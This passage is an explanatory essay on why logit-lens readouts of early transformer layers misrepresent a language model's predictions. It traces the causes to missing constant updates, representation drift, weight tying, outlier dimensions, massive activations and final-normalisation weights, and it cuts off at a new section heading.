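# Why early-layer readouts of residual networks are biased and miscalibrated

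## What is being read when a middle layer is turned into word probabilities?

A residual network is a neural network whose layers add to a running vector instead of replacing it. Each layer computes an update from the current vector, adds it to that vector, and passes the sum to the next layer. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in 2015 for classifying images, where it let people train far deeper networks than before. Almost all large language models now use it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, uses the final version of the running vector to compute how probable every token in its vocabulary is as the next one.

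The vector at each earlier layer has as many entries as the final one, so anyone with access to the network can put it through the same output step and get a full set of word probabilities. Researchers do this to see how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Readouts from early layers persistently favour some words over others whatever the text, and their probabilities are a poor guide to how often those words are right. To explain these faults, we need to know what the output step does and what an early readout leaves out.

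### From the running vector to probabilities

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, and researchers call that vector the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, a stored vector for the token at that position. Every layer then has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, processes each position separately. In the usual "pre-norm" design, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out step by step, both parts work from a rescaled copy of the stream and add their output to the stream itself. With the two parts lumped together as F, one layer amounts to

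h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the residual stream on arrival at layer l, and F has different weights in every layer. Counting layers from 0, a network with L layers ends with the vector h(L).

Three operations turn h(L) into probabilities. First, the final normalisation (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a fixed matrix U with one column per vocabulary item, then gives each item a score, its logit. Finally, the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. With a vocabulary of two words and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both logits gives 0.88 and 0.12, which keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence.

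Because every layer only adds, one can unroll the recursion from any starting point. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, does so from the embedding upwards, which makes the stream at any depth equal to the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written. Starting from layer l instead gives

final logits = Norm[ h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ] U

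This is exact, and it holds for every l. The direct readout of a middle layer, which researchers call the logit lens, keeps the first term and drops the rest:

logit lens at layer l = Norm[ h(l) ] U

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this operation as setting the later updates to zero. The probabilities from a middle layer are therefore what the network would output if all its remaining layers added nothing. This never happens in training, where the output step only receives h(L), with every update included. Calling these probabilities "what the model believes at layer l" is an interpretation of the arithmetic that needs an argument.

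KL divergence, perplexity and calibration are three ways to judge a readout. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For final probabilities p and readout probabilities q, it is the sum over all words v of p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the readout gives little probability to words that are likely under the final layer. If the final layer gives a word a probability of 1 and the readout gives it 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits (with logarithms to base 2; natural logarithms give nats). Perplexity compares predictions with the actual text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so a perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A readout is calibrated if its probabilities match actual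 frequencies, so that about 70% of the tokens given a probability of 70% turn out to be correct. A readout could be well calibrated and still have a large KL divergence from the final layer, since a guess based on word frequencies alone can be perfectly calibrated.

### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2, and where it failed

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post is mainly about the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and the transpose of that matrix to turn vectors into logits at the output. Vectors at either end therefore make sense when translated into tokens, and nostalgebraist wanted to know whether the ones in between do too.

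The intermediate readouts mostly made sense. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then increasingly good candidates. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". The final top-ranked token usually ranked high by the middle of the network. The post cautioned that in these middle layers the order of the candidates might be wrong and the probabilities "may not be perfectly calibrated".

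There were exceptions even in GPT-2. Given a passage that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then begins the phrase again, the model correctly predicts "plasma". The repetition makes the word easy to predict, but it reaches the top of the readout only in the last few layers. Some representation of the word must have been available all along, in a form that the lens did not decode.

The post's larger claim was that GPT-2 moves away from its input almost immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine a guess about the output. The evidence was the KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's readout, which dropped sharply after the first layer and then fell smoothly. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is not symmetric and does not measure distance, so the size of a drop doesn't show how far the model moved. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from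 the input instead, the jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The correction makes the early departure from the input look less dramatic, but the readouts still converge smoothly towards the final output.

How much of this was peculiar to GPT-2? Quite a lot, it turned out. By 2021 nostalgebraist had tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and it failed to extract useful information. He proposed a variant that keeps the last layer and skips only the ones in between:

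Norm[ h(l) + F_last(h(l)) ] U

Here F_last is the final layer, run directly on the early state. nostalgebraist reported that this variant helped dramatically with some models, but Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Where adding back this one layer does make a state more readable, the layer probably converts the state in some way that the plain logit lens leaves out.

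Belrose and colleagues found that the readout also fails on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and OPT-125M, the smallest in a family from Meta. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top-ranked token is often the current input token. To address this, they introduced the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's state with a fitted map before converting it to word probabilities.

In newer models the lens does not fail outright, but it reveals little in the lower half of the network. Csordás and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from a school mathematics dataset. The readout's KL divergence from the final output, and the overlap between its top five tokens and the model's, began to improve markedly only around the middle of the network. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) had reported a similar pattern in smaller models, with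 very little progress towards a prediction in the first half. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the lens's unfaithfulness in early layers as well established, and Barez and colleagues note that the method assumes the state is already in the format that the output layer expects.

### Why it seemed reasonable

nostalgebraist gave two reasons, both about training, to expect an early state to be readable at all. First, a layer that adds to its input leaves that input intact unless training makes it do otherwise, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. Second, most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weights, many small changes incur a smaller penalty than one big change, so a network trained with weight decay should spread its changes over many layers.

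These are tendencies rather than guarantees, and the post gave a counterexample. A network could perform the same overall computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vector by some arbitrary amount at every layer. It would lose no information and produce the same final output, but applying the unembedding to any intermediate state would give meaningless word probabilities. The additive form allows this because a layer that adds Rh − h to h, where R is a rotation, outputs Rh.

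A more formal argument predates the logit lens by three years. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, were studying image classifiers, and they argued that residual layers perform something close to gradient descent on the state itself. Write loss(h) for the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state h. The loss of the whole network then splits up exactly into the loss at layer l and the change that each later layer makes:

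loss(h(L)) = loss(h(l)) + [ loss(h(l+1)) − loss(h(l)) ] + … + [ loss(h(L)) − loss(h(L−1)) ]

Now suppose the updates are small. A first-order Taylor expansion says that each bracket is roughly the inner product of the layer's update with the gradient g, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest from the current state:

loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(l)) + F(h(l)) · g(l) + … + F(h(L−1)) · g(L−1)

The leftover terms are second order in the updates. Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do this by making the inner products on the right negative. An inner product is negative when the update points at least slightly downhill. This is called iterative inference because each layer moves the state towards a better prediction and the next layer continues from there.

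If this is right, an early state is a rough draft of the final one, and it makes sense to put it through the output step. Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the final classifier after earlier blocks of their image networks (a block is a residual layer) and found that accuracy rose gradually from one block to the next. In networks that change the size of their state partway up, they could do this only within the last stage, where the state has the shape the classifier takes. They also measured the cosine between each block's update and the loss gradient on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It was negative for every block, and more strongly so near the top.

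The early blocks fit the theory less well. In two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing the very first block made accuracy collapse. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks build new representations while higher blocks refine existing ones. Because the expansion relies on small updates, it is least trustworthy in the early layers, where readability is most in doubt.

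Another way to test for refinement is to run layers more than once. When the same team ran the last block of a 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, scaling down its output to stop the activations from exploding, accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%. But the test set had only about 51 such images, and the average test loss got worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeatedly runs a chosen range of layers in language models with frozen weights, and reports results consistent with refinement.

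### Testing the argument on language models

Nothing in the Taylor expansion is specific to images, so it should apply equally to transformers. Belrose and colleagues checked this on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, using a sample of roughly 16 million tokens. In every layer, the cosine between the layer's update and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time.

The cosines were also tiny, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude. For comparison, the team computed the cosines between 250 random vectors with as many dimensions as the gradient (about 8.4 million, since the calculation covers a whole text sequence at once). Virtually all the measured cosines lay below the 5th percentile of the random ones, −0.0006, so the downhill tendency is more than noise.

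A cosine of −0.05 puts the update at about 93 degrees to the gradient, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Only 0.05 squared, or a quarter of one percent, of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and this is the largest value observed. The rest is perpendicular to the gradient, so the first-order argument does not account for it. Some of it surely does useful work, such as preparing information for later layers or later positions in the text, and some may change how the stream encodes what it already contains. The cosine test cannot distinguish the two, and its result is compatible with a large amount of both.

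Deleting layers also tests how similar neighboring states are. When layer l is removed, layer l+1 receives h(l) instead of h(l+1). If the network's performance barely changes, the two states must be similar enough for layer l+1 to work with either. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues showed that residual image classifiers still work after such deletions, while comparable networks without skip connections do not. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B, replacing each layer in turn with one that passes its input through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

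Lad and colleagues found the same pattern across four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer made predictions extremely uncertain, while deleting a middle layer or swapping it with a neighbour did little harm. Swapping did less harm than deletion, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers matters less than their presence. They explain the first layer's importance by describing it as an extension of the embedding, without which the later layers receive unfamiliar input. The first layer is also unusually important in much larger models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports perplexities above 10,000 after its removal, and the same pattern in two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) reports that when layers were bypassed in transformers up to Llama-3.1-70B,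 the damage was again concentrated near the input, often with a spike at the first layer.

In some models, removing even one layer does noticeable damage. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that in one 24-layer transformer, removing layer 5 raises perplexity by 5.1%, removing layer 15 raises it by 5.4%, and removing both raises it by 11.8%, a little more than the sum. The last layer can also matter a great deal. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that removing it from Llama2-7B raises perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, with nearly all of the damage due to the loss of that layer's MLP. Csordás and colleagues report that skipping a layer in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B barely changes what later layers compute, but affects the current prediction about as much as skipping a lower one. Late layers therefore work largely independently of one another but still contribute to the prediction.

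### What moving downhill does not guarantee

If every layer moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss, and almost any single layer can be removed without much harm, does it follow that the output step can read an early state?

Downhill steps in the later layers do not guarantee a good early readout. The expansion's first term, loss(h(l)), is the loss of the logit lens at layer l, and training acts on the total without putting separate pressure on that term. A network with a final loss of 2 nats might have a readout loss of 3 at some early layer and improve by 1 afterward, or it might have a readout loss of 12 and improve by 10. The later layers move downhill in both cases, but the early readout is useless in the second. The guarantee is even weaker if the gradient is computed through the remaining layers, as in ordinary backpropagation, because a downhill step then improves the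 prediction the network will make with those layers in place, and the logit lens removes them.

The deletion experiments have a similar gap, because they test whether neighbouring layers are compatible, while the logit lens requires an early layer to be compatible with an output step that may be thirty layers later. If a network rotated its coordinates by 3 degrees per layer, adjacent states would have a cosine of 0.999, and deleting one layer would have little effect. But after thirty layers the rotation would reach 90 degrees, and a direction that represented a word in the early layer would be unrelated to that word at the output.

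The change need not be gradual either. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examines a language model that is not a transformer but has the same kind of residual stream. Its first layer and layer 39 are indispensable, but about half of its layers can be removed with minimal effect on accuracy. GPT-2 Small is similarly robust. This result is consistent with a single set of coordinates throughout the network, but the study notes that it fits just as well with several distinct spaces, such as one before the first layer, one through the middle, and one after layer 39. In such a network, nearly every middle layer would be expendable, and the logit lens would still fail until the very end. GPT-Neo, where restoring the last layer made some difference, looks a bit like this.

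TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables, can hold an answer in its state well before the output step can read it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes tests on simple arithmetic relations, including z = a + b·c. A linear probe, a linear map fitted to extract one quantity from the state, already recovers z well at layer 5. A linear map cannot multiply b by c, so the state must by then contain something close to the product. The logit lens recovers z only in much later layers.

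## Why do early states not fit the output layer?

An early state can fail to fit the output layer even when it already contains the answer, as in TabPFN. This mismatch can have five causes, each of which needs a different repair.

| What is wrong at the early layer | What would repair it |
|---|---|
| Later layers add much the same vector to every state, and the readout leaves it out | Add the average of the missing updates |
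| The state holds its information along different directions from the final state | Multiply by a matrix that turns the old directions into the new ones |
| A few coordinates are enormous at this layer and ordinary at the last one, or the reverse | Reset or rescale those coordinates |
| The learned weights of the final normalisation suit only the last layer's statistics | Rescale the state to match those statistics, or fit a new normalisation for each layer |
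| The network has not worked out the answer yet | Run the remaining layers |

The causes overlap in practice. For instance, a huge coordinate with nearly the same value for every token is also effectively a constant offset, so adding a constant can correct it.

### What the skip connection guarantees

The skip connection copies h(l) unchanged into h(l+1). Without it, h(l+1) = f(h(l)), and someone could rotate the state at layer 10 by any amount and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The output would stay the same, so it would be meaningless to ask whether a direction at layer 10 is "the same" as a direction at layer 20.

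With a skip connection this no longer works, because the copying path has no weights that could undo the rotation. The rotation R has to apply to every state at once. Each layer must then undo R when it reads the stream and apply R when it writes to it, so that F becomes F′(h′) = R F(R⁻¹h′). Starting from Rh(l), the next state is

Rh(l) + R F(h(l)) = R h(l+1)

and if the unembedding undoes R as well, every logit is the same as before. One rotation shared by all layers, with matching weights, therefore changes nothing. Separate rotations for separate layers would change the network. In this sense all layers share a space, and comparing a direction at layer 10 with one at layer 20 is a real question with a real answer.

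The argument still holds when the model includes normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change, and researchers can fold its learned weights into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which they can fold into the weights too. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, rewrote the model this way without changing its output probabilities.

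A shared space does not imply a shared code, however. The training loss reads only h(L), so it makes no difference to the loss whether the evidence for "cat" lies along the output direction for "cat" from the start or arrives there in the last layer. Suppose an early state keeps that evidence along a direction u, and the unembedding looks for it along a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. A later layer can compute

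F(h) = (h · u)(w − u)

which removes the evidence from u and writes the same amount along w. Rotating the whole state, as in nostalgebraist's counterexample, does this for many directions at once. The skip connection preserves information by default, but any later layer can erase it and write it elsewhere.

*Copy Suppression* reports a similar effect for the current word in GPT-2 Small. After the first layer's MLP has written to the stream, deleting the word's original embedding from the stream slightly lowers the model's loss. By then the MLP's output already carries the word's identity.

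In practice, layers are limited in how much they can rewrite. A layer in a pre-norm model reads the normalised state, so it has no access to the original state's length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can match that length only on average, and will overshoot or undershoot for unusual tokens. An attempt to erase a direction will then leave some of the old content behind.

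Large rewrites also need large updates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate. If each of L layers contributes an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so a new layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the sum. After 64 layers, that is 8 times the length of a single contribution. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's update relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. It falls sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again. Wholesale rewriting is therefore most plausible in the first half and at the very end, although a layer in between could still change a few directions with a small update.

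### A missing constant and a rotation

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, A and B, and a state of two numbers. The unembedding represents A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so the first number is the logit for A and the second is the logit for B. We can leave out the final normalisation because RMSNorm without learned weights multiplies both logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change which one is larger.

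Suppose first that the later layers add (0, 3) to every state. The state (3, 1) becomes (3, 4), so the network predicts B. The state (5, 1) becomes (5, 4), so the network predicts A. The logit lens predicts A for both states, because 3 and 5 are both greater than 1. Adding (0, 3) before the readout corrects the first prediction and leaves the second unchanged.

In a real network the later updates vary from token to token, but one can still split their sum into an average and a remainder. Because the updates add up to the difference between the final state and the current one, the average is easy to calculate:

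average missing update at layer l = average of h(L) − average of h(l)

The logit lens sets both the average and the remainder to zero. Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero somewhat arbitrary, because the network may have come to rely on the average as a bias term, a constant it adds whatever the input. They first modified the logit lens by adding a learned constant b(l) to the state before the final normalisation.

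Suppose instead the later layers rotate the state by 90 degrees, with R(x, y) = (−y, x). The state (4, 1) becomes (−1, 4), so the network predicts B. The state (−4, −1) becomes (1, −4), so it predicts A. The logit lens gets both wrong. It reads (4, 1) as A, because 4 is more than 1, and (−4, −1) as B, because −1 is more than −4.

Adding the same vector to both states cannot correct both predictions. If we add (a, b), the first prediction becomes B only if b − a is more than 3, and the second becomes A only if b − a is less than −3. The missing updates are (−5, 3) and (5, −3), so their average is zero and adding it changes nothing. Multiplying the states by R corrects both predictions.

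Belrose and colleagues use the term "representation drift" for the change in how states encode information. They inferred it from changes in the covariance of the states, and added a matrix to their correction to account for it. According to the documentation of *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software for fitting these corrections, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". A matrix corrects for rotation and stretching, and a constant corrects for shifts. The uncorrected lens is still in use. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) applies it to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, while naming "basis drift" as a known flaw that leads to misaligned intermediate predictions.

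### Does sharing the input and output embeddings help?

Weight tying means using the same matrix for the input and the output, as GPT-2 does. If both ends of the network use the same coordinates, there would seem to be less reason for the middle layers to use different ones.

The input vector represents the current word, while the output vectors score candidates for the next one. In a tied network with no layers, the logit for word b after word a is the inner product of their embeddings, so it equals the logit for a after b. Real text lacks this symmetry, since "of the" is common and "the of" is rare. Each word's logit for itself is the squared length of its embedding, which will often be the highest logit. *Copy Suppression* cites a proof that such a network cannot model pairs of adjacent words perfectly. A tied network therefore tends to start from a state that predicts the current word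 again, and its layers have to remove that prediction. This may partly explain why the logit lens so often returns the input token in OPT-125M, which uses tied embeddings.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied and untied models. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model, a word's input and output vectors are practically unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.012. The best rotation of one set onto the other raises the average to 0.440, and the best linear map raises it to 0.574. The low cosine shows that an untied model does not represent words the same way at its input and output, which is not a fault in itself, since the network has to predict the next word.

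The tied models were harder to read early on than the untied ones, contrary to what one would expect. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to each model and measured the divergence between the lens's readout and the model's final output. At the input of the network, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits for the untied version. They found larger gaps between tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and untied Pythia-2.8B (17 bits against 7) and between tied Qwen3-4B and untied Qwen3-8B (25 against 12), though the two Qwen models also differ in size. In these last two comparisons, the divergences of the tied and untied models began to converge around layer 10.

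The largest of these numbers probably reflect how hard the map is to fit as well as how much the state contains. A readout that gave every word the same probability would be at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size away from the final output, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and 17.2 bits for Qwen3. The fitted readouts of the tied models were about that far away or further, so the fitting probably stopped well short of the best available map. The OLMo comparison doesn't have this problem, but it rests on one training run of each kind, with different versions of the training data.

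Lopardo and colleagues attribute the difference to an imbalance in training. During the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix came from its use at the output. The finished matrix is also more similar to the untied model's output matrix than to its input matrix, with cosines of 0.719 and 0.525 after the best linear alignment. When the team multiplied the input gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and the altered model performed no better overall on other tasks.

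Smaller models still commonly tie their input and output embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Many large current models therefore lack the shared matrix that made the logit lens seem natural for GPT-2. GPT-Neo-2.7B has one, but the logit lens still fails on it until late in the network, so sharing the matrix doesn't keep intermediate states in output coordinates.

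### Outlier dimensions

A rotation affects many coordinates, but individual coordinates can also distort a readout. Transformers have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the stream whose values are far larger or vary far more than the rest. A large coordinate adds directly to the logit of every word whose output vector has a sizeable entry in that position. It also increases the length of the state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates.

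Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity between the states of two tokens, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

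This dominance grows with depth. In GPT-2's embedding layer, similarities computed without the three most influential coordinates explained 99.6% of the variance in the original similarities. In the final layer, they explained only 23%. An early state and a final state can therefore differ greatly in shape, even if most of their coordinates are comparable.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, tested whether predictions depend on these outlier coordinates by disabling them in every layer of several models. In RoBERTa, setting the normalisation weight and bias of one outlier to zero in all 12 layers raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to all the outliers raised it to 7.85, while disabling an ordinary coordinate barely affected the loss. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate to zero in one layer at a time. They reached the more modest conclusion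 that the coordinates dominating similarity do not dominate the model's output in the same way.

The two findings are compatible, because removing a coordinate from every layer does more damage than removing it once, and a coordinate can matter a lot without accounting for 99% of the output. For the logit lens, though, the second result is a reason not to judge the harm by size alone, because a coordinate of 180 adds nothing directly to the logits if the normalisation weight or the unembedding cancels it.

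The outliers also change with depth. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that in both BERT and RoBERTa, one outlier coordinate is disruptive in layers 4 to 6 and a different one in layers 10 and 11. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the variance of the states from then on. A readout that depends on whether such a coordinate is present could do very badly at some layers, even if the rest of the state were perfectly readable.

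The most relevant evidence comes from *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), which examined outlier coordinates in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates, and most were not outliers in earlier layers.

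In five of the eight models, these outlier coordinates raise the probability of frequent words. When all of Pythia 12B's coordinates except its 36 outliers were set to zero, 5,084 in total, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Setting the outliers to zero instead reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made the predictions more varied. The outliers add about 5 to the logit of a favoured word such as "the", even when the other coordinates outweigh them and the model predicts something else.

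This closely resembles the constant (0, 3) in the two-word example. The last layers add a nearly fixed amount to the logits of certain words, and a readout that stops earlier leaves most of it out. Adding 5 to a word's logit multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected word by e⁵, or about 150. The three exceptions are OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, where the outliers' contributions to the logits sum to almost zero, and Stable LM 12B, which has no clearly favoured word.

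### Massive activations

Some of the largest values occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations as values above 100 that are also at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

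These values matter to the model because they are constant. When the team set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, perplexity went to infinity, but setting them to their average values left it unchanged at 5.47. Massive activations differ from ordinary outlier dimensions, which are large for many tokens. The team found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none contained a massive activation.

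In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how newer models add massive activations to the stream and later remove them. Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 14 adds the massive activations, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Qwen3 14B adds them at block 14 of 80 and removes them at block 79. This is direct evidence that late layers erase what early layers wrote. Any logit lens reading taken between these blocks includes values that the output step almost never receives in normal operation.

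The values usually come from an MLP that responds to one direction s in its normalised input h. Its output in the affected coordinates is roughly λ(s · h)², where λ is large. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so the square stays small. But in every model the team tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered the response when placed at the start of a text.

Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes these tokens from one another. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest coordinates of their states average about 2,557 and −1,507, so a typical state has a length of nearly 3,000. RMSNorm rescales it to a length of 64, the square root of the model's 4,096 coordinates. The two large values become about 55 and −33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The logit lens would therefore give nearly the same word probabilities for every such token, whatever the other coordinates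 contained.

Other studies find the same persistence. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the massive activation emerges at one layer, and that the state then keeps its length and direction across later layers and different inputs. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports early emergence in a GPT model, Pythia 160M and image transformers. In ResNet18, an image-classifying residual network, the values grew gradually from layer to layer. Without skip connections, large values still emerged early but mostly did not persist through the network.

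Changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation schemes. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave small models a separate, protected channel from which the answer is read, but massive activations reappeared inside that channel.

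Massive activations can explain only a small part of the logit lens's failures, because in many models they affect just the first token and a few punctuation marks. They can ruin the readout at those positions and distort averages over a whole state or text that includes them. Ordinary outlier dimensions are less extreme but affect most tokens, so they are more likely to cause a fault that persists throughout a text.

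### The final normalisation and the growing stream

The final normalisation has learned weights of its own. For a state h, RMSNorm computes

Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the coordinates and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own weight in g. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, and often adds a learned bias at the end. Training sets these weights and biases using last-layer states alone.

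If the second coordinate of a final state in the two-word vocabulary example is usually four times as large as the first, the normalisation might have weights of 1 and 1/4 to even them out. An early state of (2, 3), from a layer where the two coordinates are still similar in size, contains more evidence for B. But the weights turn it into a multiple of (2, 0.75), so the readout predicts A. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 before the normalisation corrects this.

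Macocco and colleagues found a real example in Pythia 12B. The final LayerNorm has 52 unusually large weights, 16 of which fall on the last layer's 36 outlier coordinates, and 39 unusually large biases, 20 of which fall on those same coordinates. The normalisation therefore amplifies several coordinates that mostly become outliers only near the end of the network. When applied to an earlier layer, it amplifies those coordinates by the same weights, whatever values they hold. It also adds the biases at full strength, although the rest of the state has not yet grown to balance them.

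The length of the stream also changes with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that across the layers it analysed, the length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The average growth per layer is about 11%, 8% and 33% respectively. A linear model of how the state changes with depth, with the logarithm of the length as one input, gave similar rates of 14%, 11% and 29%.

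We would expect the state's length to grow as layers add updates to it. If the updates are independent, the length grows with the square root of their number, so 64 updates of length 1 add up to a length of about 8. If they all point the same way, it grows in direct proportion to their number, and the same updates add up to a length of 64. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes that growth can be close to proportional early in training, when the layers' outputs point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding.

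Pre-norm architectures do little to prevent this. Each layer normalises the stream before using it, so the layer's output depends far more on the state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. A large coordinate therefore does little to disrupt the forward computation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy. One reduces each layer's input or output, for example by dividing the normalised input by the square root of the depth. The other replaces the single stream with several parallel streams or with a learned combination of earlier states.

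Growth in the residual stream makes the logit lens overweight early content, even though doubling an entire state leaves its normalised version unchanged. In the full network, h(l) contributes to the final logits in proportion to h(l) divided by the length of h(L), whereas the logit lens divides h(l) by its own length. If the stream grows by a factor of 4.4 between layers l and L, the lens gives the early content 4.4 times the weight it has in the actual output, which also affects how confident the readout looks.

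A correction for each layer can rescale coordinates to suit the final weights, but it cannot fully reproduce how later layers change a state's length, because that change varies from token to token. Two states with the same direction but different lengths are identical after normalisation, yet a later update of a given size will turn the shorter one further.

### Answers that the network has not computed

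An early state sometimes lacks information that the final prediction depends on, though all the repairs so far assume it is there. Suppose two texts produce the same early state, (2, 1), and attention in a later layer then brings in an earlier word that differs between them. One state stays at (2, 1) and predicts A, while the other becomes (2, 5) and predicts B. Any readout that uses only the early state gives the same answer for both texts, so it gets one of them wrong. If the two texts are equally common, the best it can do is give A and B a probability of one half each.

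The missing information is often at another token position, and attention has not yet copied it to the current one. A fitted map that uses only the current position cannot recover it, however flexible the map is.

In an intermediate case, the state contains everything needed to compute an answer, but not the answer itself. If a TabPFN state contained b and c separately but not their product, extracting b·c would take a nonlinear decoder, such as a small neural network trained on the same state. It would be hard to call this a change of coordinates, because the decoder would be doing a multiplication that the model had not yet done.

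How well a correction works depends on what we allow it to compute. If a constant or a matrix repairs the readout, the information was present in a simple form that the output layer could not use directly. If only a more powerful decoder succeeds, the decoder may be doing computation that the missing layers would have done. If a linear map fails, we need another test to tell whether the state lacks the information or holds it in a more complicated form.

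## Which words do early readouts wrongly favour?

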